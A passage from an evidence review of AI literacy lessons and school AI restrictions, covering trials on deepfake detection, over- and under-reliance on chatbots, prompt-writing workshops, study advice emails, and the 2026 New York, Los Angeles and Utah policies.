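Two more recent courses seem to have avoided this. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to a control group. Written tips with example pictures improved detection of fakes by 13 percentage points, without a detectable rise in suspicion of real images. Kamali and colleagues gave 32 American intelligence analysts a half-hour class that warned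 them not to rely on any single clue. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, mostly because they accepted more of the real photographs. All the analysts took the class, so some of the gain could have come from practice on the 40 images they judged beforehand.

Geissler and colleagues also tested the effect of practice separately, which none of the drug education trials did. They gave people the same tips as text, illustrated text or a game, and had another group practise with feedback but no tips. Neither the game nor the practice worked better than the illustrated text.

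The gains from these lessons were no longer significant after two weeks. By contrast, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, trained people to spot faces made by five AI generators and found no significant decline in accuracy five months later, although only 342 of the original 524 participants took the second test.

People can remember a lesson perfectly and still find that it no longer applies. Before designing their training, Guo and colleagues inspected 100 images from each generator and recorded how many had each flaw:

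| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | GRAM-HD (2023) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 21–50% | 21–50% | none | none |
| Hair merging with skin | 21–50% | over 50% | 21–50% | 21–50% | 1–20% |
| Strange patterns on skin | 1–20% | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | none |
| Skin too smooth | none | none | none | over 50% | 1–20% |

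A pupil who learned in 2023 to spot AI-generated faces by counting teeth would have found nothing wrong with the newest ones, and might even have trusted them more because they passed her test. Training on a particular generator's flaws usually produced larger gains than general training, but a school can't know which generator a scammer will use.

Newer generators don't always make more convincing faces. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people with no special training correctly identified 80% of portraits made with ChatGPT and 89% of those made with Google's Imagen 3, far more than the untrained participants in Gray and colleagues' study identified from a 2021 generator. The best AI systems now do this better than young adults, but are worse at judging how likely they are to be right. A school might reasonably wonder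 whether to teach this skill or tell pupils to ask an AI system instead.

### Letting AI do the checking

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, studied how AI help affects people's own judgement. The study had 67 participants and three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants saw four news items, each a headline with a picture, and judged whether they were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone.

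The chatbot improved accuracy by 21 percentage points while people were using it. But their unaided accuracy right after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and the whole decline was in spotting fakes. Of the 67 people, 18 went from doubting the chatbot to trusting it, and some of them said it had taught them to recognise true information.

The experiment gives good reason to doubt that people learn to judge news by talking to a chatbot that does it for them. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot damaged their judgement. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points, with an interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. If people had lost a skill, they should have lacked it then too. They may have done worse later in the session because discussing four items for up to nine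 rounds each left them tired or less alert. No group judged the news without AI for four weeks, so boredom with the study could also explain some of the decline.

Before the experiment, the researchers removed the six news items that the chatbot had got wrong, so relying on it carried little risk. Outside the laboratory, people who relied on a chatbot would sometimes accept wrong answers.

When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better alone afterwards. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a school should test pupils without the chatbot before deciding which version of it teaches them most.

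### What carries over well, weakly or not at all

The earlier fields' warnings about evidence also apply to AI education. Be Internet Awesome improved knowledge and confidence without any clear change in behaviour, as some drug courses did. Phishing training appeared effective in small laboratory studies but much less so in large workplace trials, as happened with several drug and sex education programmes when they expanded. Anyone funding AI lessons should expect small effects on behaviour and insist on a control group. In the hospital trial, the click rate ranged from 2% to 31% depending on the email, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not have shown whether the training worked.

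The preference for comprehensive programmes over avoidance messages carries over only weakly to AI. The evidence for it was mixed even in sex education, and with AI the better approach depends on the behaviour. The case for comprehensive programmes is strongest for tasks where a pupil will use AI anyway and can check the result, and weakest for essays and companion chatbots, where most of the protection may come from using the product less. The case for practising skills is also weaker than it looked, since a game about deepfakes did no better than a page of illustrated tips.

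The effect sizes don't carry over to AI. A 9-point fall in heavy drinking is no basis for estimating how many fewer wrong answers pupils would accept from a chatbot. The trials of abstinence teaching also don't show that blocking AI would fail. The refusal training that D.A.R.E. and its successors relied on is of little use here, because it prepares pupils to turn down a friend at a party, while a pupil tempted to use a chatbot is more likely to be alone and facing a deadline.

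## What trials of AI literacy lessons have found

*The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis of school courses, combined 57 results from 16 articles and found an average effect size of 0.89, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.24. An effect of that size would put the average pupil who took a course ahead of about 81% of pupils who didn't. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, which covered 64 earlier studies, found a similar effect size of 0.90.

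By comparison, interactive drug courses had an average effect of only 0.21. But that figure is for drug use, while the 2026 meta-analysis looked at AI literacy, which researchers usually measure with quizzes or pupils' ratings of themselves. According to *Train Yourself as an LLM*, evaluations of AI literacy tools typically stop at self-ratings. Pupils are also likely to learn at least something about AI from any course on it. The effect of 0.89 is therefore good evidence that the courses teach something, but very little evidence that pupils use chatbots more safely afterwards.

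The meta-analysis found no significant differences by school level, publication year or publication type, and concluded that the courses work consistently in different contexts. With only 16 articles, it could easily have missed such differences.

A school module on responsible chatbot use shows how far quiz results, confidence and behaviour can diverge. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), pupils in six East Asian secondary-school classes wrote prompts (requests to a chatbot) for three imaginary situations: being curious about a biology topic, having a geography quiz the next day, and being stuck on maths homework. An AI marker explained what was wrong with each prompt, and pupils could try again.

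Afterwards, pupils rated their ability to learn with AI about 10% higher. Their average score on a six-question quiz was 4.4 both before and after. Xiao and colleagues think the quiz was too easy to show progress, and later rewrote it. The share of prompts that gave the chatbot any background information rose from 4% in the first exercise to 11% in the last. But in the maths exercise, 36% of pupils' final prompts still asked for the solution outright. At least some pupils had learned the rule, and one wrote afterwards that asking AI for answers means learning nothing.

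The trial of the module had no control group, so even the small improvement could have come from practice with the website. Only a few other trials have compared the behavior of people who took a lesson with that of people who didn't.

### A text about ChatGPT's mistakes

An AI literacy lesson can be as simple as a page of text. In October 2024, Puppart and Aru tested one such lesson on 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19, from 10 of the 72 schools they had invited. They randomly assigned 19 pupils to read an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts the next word, with screenshots of its mistakes and tips on using it well, which took them about four minutes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All the pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles designed for 7th- and 8th-graders. Each puzzle came with ChatGPT's answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four.

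| | Read the text | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers (over-reliance) | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected right answers (under-reliance) | 37% | 19% |
| *d'* (skill at telling them apart) | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance. Judging from the spread of scores, the text's true effect might be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The increase in under-reliance is statistically significant, but its size is also very uncertain (about 2 to 33 points). Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who had rushed through the text in under 30 seconds, which left the more patient readers in the taught group and should, if anything, have made the text look better.

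The most likely explanation seems to be that the text made pupils distrust ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because distrust should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall by 7 points, although the trial was too small to confirm a fall of that size.

They also suggest that quick thinking leads to over-reliance, since pupils who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them. But pupils who took longer over right answers also rejected more of them. Perhaps the slower pupils were more doubtful in general, or had more trouble with the puzzles. Telling pupils to slow down might therefore have the same drawback as the text.

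Pupils who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT also had to be able to do the maths themselves. Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times but went on to find the right one only 22 times.

Short texts don't always have this effect. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT, and mostly studied university students. The Estonian trial had so few pupils that the two results may not conflict.

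Other attempts to make people warier have also done little to protect them from mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which an inoculation lesson lowered people's general trust in AI but did not make them less influenced by particular pieces of AI misinformation. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning that ChatGPT displays. They gave 186 medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses, then showed them an argument from ChatGPT for whichever diagnosis they had not chosen. Students switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Because students seldom switched even without the warning, it had little room to reduce switching.

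Trust may still matter, because Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, found that programming students who trusted a chatbot more were worse at accepting its good advice and rejecting its bad advice. This correlation, among 432 students, doesn't show that a lesson in distrust would make the trusting students better at telling good advice from bad.

### Why suspicion costs more as AI improves

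Half of the AI answers in the Estonian trial were wrong, but current chatbots would get nearly all puzzles of that kind right. One can use the trial's percentages to work out how much the same suspicion would hurt users of a better chatbot.

Count a mistake as either accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. The number of mistakes per 100 answers is then:

right answers × under-reliance + wrong answers × over-reliance

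If the AI is right 95 times out of 100, this gives:

- control group: 95 × 0.19 + 5 × 0.56 = 21 mistakes
- pupils who read the text: 95 × 0.37 + 5 × 0.49 = 37 or 38 mistakes (37 with unrounded rates)

The table repeats the calculation, using unrounded rates, for worse chatbots.

| How often the AI is right | Mistakes per 100, control group | Mistakes per 100, read the text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47 | 46 |
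| 50% | 38 | 43 |
| 80% | 26 | 39 |
| 95% | 21 | 37 |

As the AI improves, control pupils make far fewer mistakes because they accept most of its right answers. Pupils who read the text benefit much less because they reject more than a third of the right answers. The text would reduce mistakes only if the AI were wrong more than about 71% of the time.

This illustration uses a tiny sample and assumes that pupils' rates stay fixed, but pupils who noticed that a chatbot was usually right would probably accept more of its answers. They might also stop looking for errors and accept more of the few wrong ones.

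When an AI is right 95% of the time, its right answers outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1. Any lesson that causes general suspicion, and so makes pupils reject an extra 1% of the right answers, must therefore make them reject an extra 19% of the wrong ones to break even. When the AI is right 99% of the time, that second figure rises to 99%.

If a chatbot were right 95% of the time, the Estonian text would make pupils reject about 47 correct answers for every wrong answer it kept them from accepting. That could still be worthwhile where one wrong answer is dangerous, but not for maths puzzles.

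### Being wary of particular questions

One way to reduce this downside is to teach people which questions to be wary of asking AI. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, tried this with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had not been to university. Some watched a short animation, some saw a series of images, and a control group saw neither. The analysis covered 592 people, who rated out of 5 how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various health questions.

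For riskier questions, the average was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For less risky questions, the lessons made no difference. In the lesson material, Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What’s the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?* says that people can ask ChatGPT to simplify information from a trusted source, but should avoid asking it to diagnose their symptoms.

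This is a comprehensive programme on a very small scale. It teaches people which questions to avoid asking AI and how to use it more safely for others. It doesn't seem to have caused the general suspicion that the Estonian text did. But Ayre and colleagues measured only intentions, and people who have just learned which questions to avoid may say they will avoid them, then ask them anyway when they are ill and can't get an appointment.

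### A workshop with practice

Clerc and colleagues had pupils practise with a chatbot. They built on a study by Rania Abdelghani and colleagues, who gave middle-school pupils science problems and access to ChatGPT. Pupils in that earlier study produced deep and accurate explanations only about half the time. They had trouble choosing good prompts and often did not challenge unsatisfactory answers. Those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling a good prompt from a vague one.

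In the two-hour French workshop, pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and discussed common problems in AI answers. Then each small group received a goal and a ready-made prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised it or asked more questions if the answer was unsatisfactory. Two days later, these pupils and a control group spent 90 minutes using a chatbot to help them with six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of those prompts left out important details.

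| | Workshop (76 pupils) | Control (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

These results are more encouraging than the Estonian ones. Workshop pupils questioned the chatbot more, and they didn't become much more likely to reject good prompts (the 5-point difference could be due to chance). When control pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower than when they kept it. Workshop pupils' scores didn't drop when they did this.

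It is less clear that the pupils became better at telling good prompts from vague ones. Their *d'*, a measure of this ability, was higher (0.53 against 0.28), but the difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly encouraged pupils to act on problems they had already noticed, which is plausible.

The trial was not randomised. Classes were assigned to the workshop according to school timetables, so those classes may have been better at science from the start. The figures for follow-up questions also cover only pupils who had accepted a vague prompt. Fewer workshop pupils than control pupils did so, and the two sets of pupils may have differed in ways other than having had the workshop.

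Clerc and colleagues' calculations allow for each pupil answering several questions but not for similarities between classmates. With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example, the margins of error would be about one and a half times as wide. The difference in follow-up questions would probably still be significant, but the differences in vague prompts and final scores would not. The workshop probably led pupils to ask more follow-up questions, but the evidence that it led to better answers is weak.

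Pupils' self-ratings were almost unrelated to their final scores, with a correlation of 0.01 for a questionnaire about AI and 0.04 for one on how well they monitored their own thinking. This second result conflicts with Abdelghani and colleagues' earlier finding that pupils who rated their self-monitoring higher handled the chatbot better.

### Advice on studying with AI

People can get better answers with a chatbot's help without learning more. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) used exam results to measure how two sets of emails affected students in a compulsory statistics course at a selective Chilean university. Gallegos had built the students a chatbot using ten terms of lecture notes, problem sets and past exams. All of them could use it, but only students chosen at random received the emails.

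Before the midterm exam, one group received three emails encouraging them to use the chatbot. Before the final, Gallegos randomly divided the students again and sent one group three emails on how to use it. These emails advised students to treat the chatbot as a tutor that explains each step, gave them prompts for creating practice questions and getting feedback, and encouraged them to check its answers.

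| | Encouragement to use it (303 students) | Advice on how to use it (289 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot, without and with the emails | 51% and 62% | 49% and 60% |
| Effect on exam grade, in standard deviations | 0.05 (−0.17 to 0.28) | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) |
| Effect on the share who passed | not given | up 13 percentage points, from 65% |

Both sets of emails increased use about equally, but only the advice clearly improved grades. The improvement came from questions that students answered in their own words, with no clear effect on multiple-choice questions. Tutoring could explain this, since working through each step should help most when students have to show their reasoning. Reading the advice may also have had a larger effect than the trial measured, because 35% of the students who were not meant to receive it said they had seen it.

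Gallegos concludes that how students use AI matters more than whether they use it. The trials support this less firmly than the headline results suggest. The intervals overlap a great deal, so the difference between 0.05 and 0.21 could be due to chance. The final exam also mattered more than the midterm, so students may have taken any email about studying more seriously before it. Advice to work through steps and do practice questions is good even without a chatbot. A third group that received the same study tips with no mention of AI would have shown how much the chatbot contributed.

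Students' accounts of how they used the chatbot are only partly reassuring. Those who received the advice were more likely to say they used it very much like a tutor, but the average on that question's six-point scale barely changed. They also rated the course readings and lab sessions as less useful than other students did, so they may have replaced some of their ordinary studying with the chatbot.

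An American experiment had similar results. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) taught undergraduates some basics of construction from slides, then randomly assigned them to review the slides again, question a chatbot freely, or use the chatbot with five set prompts for each topic. The prompts asked for a simple explanation, the key points, a real example, a concept that people often confuse with the topic, and a common misconception.

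The group with set prompts averaged 12.4 out of 18 on written questions, compared with 10.5 for those who asked their own questions and 9.7 for those who reviewed the slides. Multiple-choice scores did not differ significantly. Hou and colleagues tested students in the same session and analysed 95 of the 119 recruited. They dropped 27% of the slide group but 11% of the students who used the chatbot freely, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

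This experiment shows that good prompts may help people who have them available, but not that students learned to write such prompts or would use them at home without being required to. Pupils in Xiao and colleagues' module had to write their own prompts, and improved much less.

Neither study shows whether access to AI harms learning. But for students who already have a chatbot, the studies give some reason to prefer specific advice on studying to general encouragement.

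### Resisting a persuasive chatbot

A chatbot can give bad advice by mistake, but somebody can also design one to get money out of people. *Train Yourself as an LLM*, by Fan, Ge and colleagues, is unusual in testing whether a lesson helps with the second problem. In their 15-minute game, players take the role of a chatbot in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose the replies that people would prefer, while learning how chatbots use emotion and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

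Each of the 274 American adults then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money by any means it could, and one recommended hotels and marked some as "Featured". The odds of giving in were 42% lower among people who had played the game (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.34 to 0.99).

Participants knew that no real money was at stake, and the interval only just excludes no effect. All three chatbots, including the charity's, also had lower success rates, so players may have become more resistant to requests in general. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this but see hopeful signs that players could still tell good requests from bad ones. Those who paid gave more to the charity than their counterparts in the control group (about $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot trying to take their money ($43 against $61). But these averages leave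 out everyone who refused to pay, and the groups were small.

Neither people's ratings of their own AI literacy nor their trust in AI predicted who would give in. The questionnaire did not measure whatever the game changed, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 0.89 in the school courses.

### How the lessons compare

| Lesson | Length | Practice | Tested | Main result |
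|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru's text | about 4 minutes | none | at once | more right answers rejected |
| Fan and colleagues' game | 15 minutes | playing a chatbot in training | same session | fewer people persuaded |
| Clerc and colleagues' workshop | 2 hours | checking and improving prompts | 2 days later | more follow-up questions |
| Gallegos's advice | 3 emails | up to the student | at the final exam | better grades |
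| Hou and colleagues' set prompts | one review session | using the prompts | same session | better written answers |

The lessons with practice did better than the text, but the table can't show that practice was the reason. The workshop was also about 30 times as long as the text, used a different test and had younger pupils. None of these researchers taught the same content with and without practice. Geissler and colleagues did separate practice from content in their deepfake experiment, and they found that a game was no better than illustrated tips.

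The content of the lessons may explain the results as much as the practice does. The French workshop, the Chilean emails and the American set prompts taught people specific things to do, such as asking a follow-up question or requesting a practice problem. The Estonian text included tips, but much of it explained how ChatGPT works and goes wrong. Someone who knows only that a chatbot makes mistakes can't tell which answers are wrong, so they may understandably reject more of them. This explanation fits the results, but no one has tested it directly.

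Longer training doesn't guarantee protection either. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those offered ChatGPT advice with deliberate, clinically important errors scored significantly worse than those offered advice without them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the programme may still have helped somewhat.

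### What remains untested

Nobody knows how long these effects last. In one experiment, the effect on people's ability to spot deepfakes faded within two weeks, so a lesson that works at first may have no effect by the end of term. The exam results in Chile are better evidence of a lasting effect than a same-day test would be, but the emails arrived shortly before the exam.

Two larger trials could help. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 480 vocational students in 24 classes in Chongqing, China. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, some classes practised a five-step routine for making decisions, with less help each week. Students later judged ten pieces of AI advice, some of which were sound, while others contained a factual error, ignored a constraint or didn't suit the person's values. The trial measures both over-reliance and under-reliance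 on AI, and includes a delayed test with no help.

Xiong registered the trial in August 2026, after it had finished, and the registry entry gives no results. The trial's main test of reliance compares only six classes with six others, far fewer than the 35 per group in the earlier example. More students were missing from one group than the other (17 of 120, compared with 6 of 120), which could bias the comparison. Even the delayed test came less than six weeks after the last session.

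The other trial, at Binghamton University in New York State, is due to finish on 18 December 2026. In *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, Keskar (2026) plans to recruit between 500 and 1,000 students to learn some economics without AI, with AI, with AI and a 10-minute training video, or with AI, the video and a bonus for writing good prompts. The outcomes include how often students paste in a question without trying it first, and their scores on a closed-book exam. The bonus should show whether students ignore good advice because they don't understand it or because they lack the motivation to follow it. If only the students offered the bonus use what the video taught, a school would need to change its incentives as well as its lessons.

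Lessons about most risks other than wrong answers remain untested. None of these trials measured whether a lesson makes people less dependent on companion chatbots, more careful with private data, or less likely to give an AI agent too much access. Fan and colleagues' game comes closest to a lesson about scams, but its players knew they were talking to a chatbot, unlike someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone. The lessons about wrong answers also have large gaps. Clerc and colleagues say their workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources, noticing when a chatbot flatters its user, or deciding when not to use AI at all.

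That last omission matters most for a school choosing between an avoidance message and skill building. Nearly all the lessons were designed on the assumption that people would use the chatbot, and tried to improve how they used it. Ayre and colleagues asked people to avoid some questions but didn't follow up to see whether they had. A trial that compared the two approaches directly would need one group of classes given a message to wait or stay away, one given lessons in safe use and one given neither. It would also have to measure both how much and how well pupils used AI afterwards.

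## Deciding when to restrict access, and for whom

A school can also make the chatbot unavailable, which even that trial would not test. The abstinence and drug courses left the decision to the pupil, so their poor results are weak evidence about whether restrictions work. The best evidence on that comes from restrictions on alcohol.

### What minimum drinking ages did

Many American states lowered their drinking age in the early 1970s and later raised it. By 1988 it was 21 in every state, because Congress had threatened to withhold highway money from states that refused. The states acted in different years, so researchers could compare crashes in states that had changed the age with those that had not. Shults and colleagues (2001) reviewed these comparisons for the Community Guide, whose task force also reviewed sex education. Raising the age typically reduced crashes in the affected age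 group by about 16%, and lowering it increased them by about 10%.

Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, compared Americans just under 21 with those just over. The older group drank on 21% more days. Their death rate was 9% higher, and their rate of death in motor vehicle crashes was about 15% higher. Because people don't receive new alcohol education when they turn 21 and the two groups are otherwise much alike, legal access almost certainly explains the increase in deaths.

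The US drinking age of 21 saves lives even though it doesn't stop most underage drinking. Blocking AI can likewise be worthwhile even though some pupils will get round it, which weakens a common objection to blocking.

Miron and Tetelbaum (2009), in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, are more sceptical. They found that the fall in traffic deaths came from states that had raised the drinking age before Congress pressed them to. Even in those states, the effect did not last much beyond the first year. The deaths Carpenter and Dobkin studied occurred from 1997 to 2004, so some effect seems to have lasted. But Miron and Tetelbaum may be right that a limit works best where people want to enforce it.

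A drinking age also has force because it binds the seller, and a shop that sells beer to a 16-year-old can lose its licence. The most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, yet more than half of American 11-year-olds have used one. An age limit that nobody checks is closer to an avoidance message than to a drinking age. A school block is enforced, but only on the school's own devices and network.

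### What New York, Los Angeles and Utah restricted

Three American measures of 2026 are often called bans, but they do quite different things.

| | New York City | Los Angeles | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | nearly 600,000, up to 8th grade | about 378,000, all grades | all public schools |
| Main rule | no software with student-facing generative AI | AI tools blocked on district devices and accounts | no generative AI for academic work unless a teacher authorises it |
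| Duration | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year | no end date |

New York's restriction is the broadest in what it forbids. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced a one-year moratorium on "student-facing" AI, meaning AI that pupils use themselves, on 2 September. It covers about two-thirds of the city's pupils, starting with classes for two-year-olds. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI, but New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* forbids them to use it for grading, monitoring behaviour or decisions such as promotion and graduation.

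The moratorium does not apply to assistive technology in a disabled pupil's official support plan. Other pupils with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), a guide from a civic technology group, also lists e-books and coding software as exempt, but the official policy exempts those from a separate rule limiting screen time.

High-school pupils get restricted access to AI. They must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, privacy, bias and appropriate use. Up to 50,000 of them can also join one of five pilots, with no more than five classes per school. In one pilot, pupils spend about 15 minutes a week on Quill, which helps them use evidence from a text. In another, they spend about 20 minutes a week on Edia, which coaches them through maths. Pupils on career courses can use AI under supervision where the work requires it.

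Los Angeles announced its block on the same day, to the surprise of its own board members. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that filtering software stops pupils from opening anything it classifies as an AI tool on a district laptop or tablet. The block also applies on pupils' own devices when they sign in with a district account, but not when they use a personal account. Before the block, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson in digital citizenship. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that the restriction will stay in place while the district reviews its safeguards.

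Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) restricts AI in schools without banning it, and is closer to a comprehensive programme than to a prohibition. It requires the state board of education to write a model policy. Districts must adopt or adapt the policy before July 2027, or it applies to them automatically. The model must require pupils to get a teacher's permission to use AI and must bar teachers from letting AI grade work on its own. Parents must be told in writing when a class uses generative AI. The law also adds AI to the computer science standards and lets high schools offer a supervised AI course to pupils whose parents consent.

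Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May, New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it. This reversal is weak evidence that blocks fail, though people sometimes cite it as proof, because it came within five months and reflected leaders' opinions more than pupils' behaviour. Political support has since shifted back towards restrictions. In March 2026 New York proposed leaving most decisions about pupils' use to teachers, and after parents protested, the current chancellor admitted that the draft "missed the mark". In Chicago, school board candidates are signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios.

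AI is also harder to block than it was in 2023, when the target was mostly one website. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, notes that companies are now building it into a wide range of classroom software. New York said it was disabling AI features in 38 programs its schools already used. Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC’s new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026) reported that officials had not named the programs and had admitted they had little hard data on how much AI pupils were using.

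That missing baseline will make the moratorium hard to judge. Neither city appears to have published results yet on learning or home use. A New York advisory group will deliver recommendations in April 2027, and the schools plan a "limited" evaluation of the pilots. Los Angeles can log use of its own devices to the second, but those logs won't show whether a pupil has switched to a phone.

### What phone bans did to total use

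School phone bans are the closest test of a restriction that applies only at school. *School Phone Policies and Their Association with Mental Wellbeing, Phone Use, and Social Media Use* (Goodyear et al., 2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools, 20 of which did not let pupils use phones during the school day. Pupils at the stricter schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones in school hours. Their total use on weekdays and at weekends was not clearly lower, and neither group had better mental wellbeing. The schools chose their own policies, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the results give little reason to expect a school rule to change what pupils do at home.

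Phone bans seem to do somewhat better at protecting lessons. In *Ill Communication*, Beland and Murphy (2016) found that test scores at 91 English schools rose by about 0.06 standard deviations after a ban, and by about 0.14 among the lowest-achieving pupils. A later Swedish study found no improvement. Sungu and colleagues (2025) ran a much stronger test, a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges. They found that collecting phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations. These effects are all small, but a phone ban costs very little.

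A school block on AI probably protects pupils less than a phone ban does. Phones distract pupils during lessons, when the school can take them away, but chatbots do the most damage to learning when they write homework, which happens in the evening on devices the school doesn't control. If a pupil uses chatbots for five hours a week, with one of those hours at school, a perfect block would remove a fifth of that use, and less if the pupil makes up the time at home.

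Schools can also restrict AI use without controlling anyone's phone, by moving work into the classroom. A pupil who writes the first draft by hand in class has to do the thinking, even if they have AI tools at home.

### Companion chatbots

Schools control almost none of their students' use of companion chatbots. New York prohibits them in every grade, including high school, but a teenager who talks to one at home at night is unlikely to be using a school account. Limits on use at home have to come from legislators or the companies.

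Under a California law in force since January 2026, companies that know a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Companies must also take steps to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexual material, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it would amount to a ban on minors using chatbots.

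Some companies have gone further than the law requires. In November 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Both measures restrict access, while California's reminder is a warning that appears every three hours and that teenagers can dismiss.

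There is little evidence yet on whether restricting teenagers' access to companion chatbots has reduced dependence. Companies have to know or guess a user's age, so some teenagers will get through and some adults will be shut out. Teenagers can also confide in a general-purpose chatbot, which a rule about companion products may not cover. Even so, the case for restriction is stronger for companion chatbots than for most AI products. A 14-year-old's schoolwork doesn't suffer without one, and staying away removes the risk. Isolated teenagers who found some comfort in the chatbot would lose it, so a restriction should come with a person they can talk to.

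### What access to AI does to learning

The main argument for keeping general chatbots away from pupils is that they may hinder learning. Researchers have run several experiments in which people use AI and then work without it.

The maths study Kohn cites is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths problems with a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, with a tutoring version that gave teacher-written hints and withheld the answer, or, in the control group, with only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as it.

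The safeguards removed the harm, but the extra success in practice did not lead to higher exam scores. The plain chatbot ran on GPT-4, which got many of the problems wrong, so a newer model might have done less harm.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that hope. The researchers recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments and gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the right answers. After 10 to 15 minutes, they removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used GPT-5 solved fewer of these problems than people who had worked alone.

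*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the reverse. At Middlebury, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. The students took one test immediately afterwards and another about a week later, both without AI.

| Average score without AI | After using or being allowed AI | Control group |
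|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 76% | 89% |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 53.9% | 50.0% |

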